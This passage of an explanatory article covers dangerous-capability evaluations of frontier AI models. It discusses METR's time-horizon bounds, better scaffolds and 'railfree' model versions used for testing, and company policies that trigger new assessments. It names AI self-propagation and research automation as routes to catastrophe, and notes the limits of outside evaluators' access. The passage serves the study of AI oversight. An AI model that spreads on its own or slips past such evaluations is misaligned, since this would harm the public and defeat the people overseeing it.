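That is five times the measured horizon, or about 2.3 doublings, so a later scaffold that doubled the horizon would use up less than half of the margin. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation stayed below 20 hours, less than it thought an AI would need to cause a catastrophe by automating research or spreading on its own.

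The bound applied only to OpenAI, but Anthropic's progress suggests it was less conservative than it looked. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours by February 2026. The calculation allowed for METR's scaffolds to keep improving as they had before, but not for a sudden jump. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

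To account for later scaffolds, some companies' written policies call for stronger testing at the start. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) calls for testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up Codex. Other policies schedule new tests, as Anthropic's did in 2024. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

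Anthropic's policy now has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, in a comment that thezvi quotes, reads METR's November report as evidence that the company has already crossed it. Acceleration depends on the combination of Anthropic's models, scaffolds, computing budgets and staff, so testing a single model can't settle whether she is right. The acceleration also happens before models are released, when outside evaluators usually have the least access.
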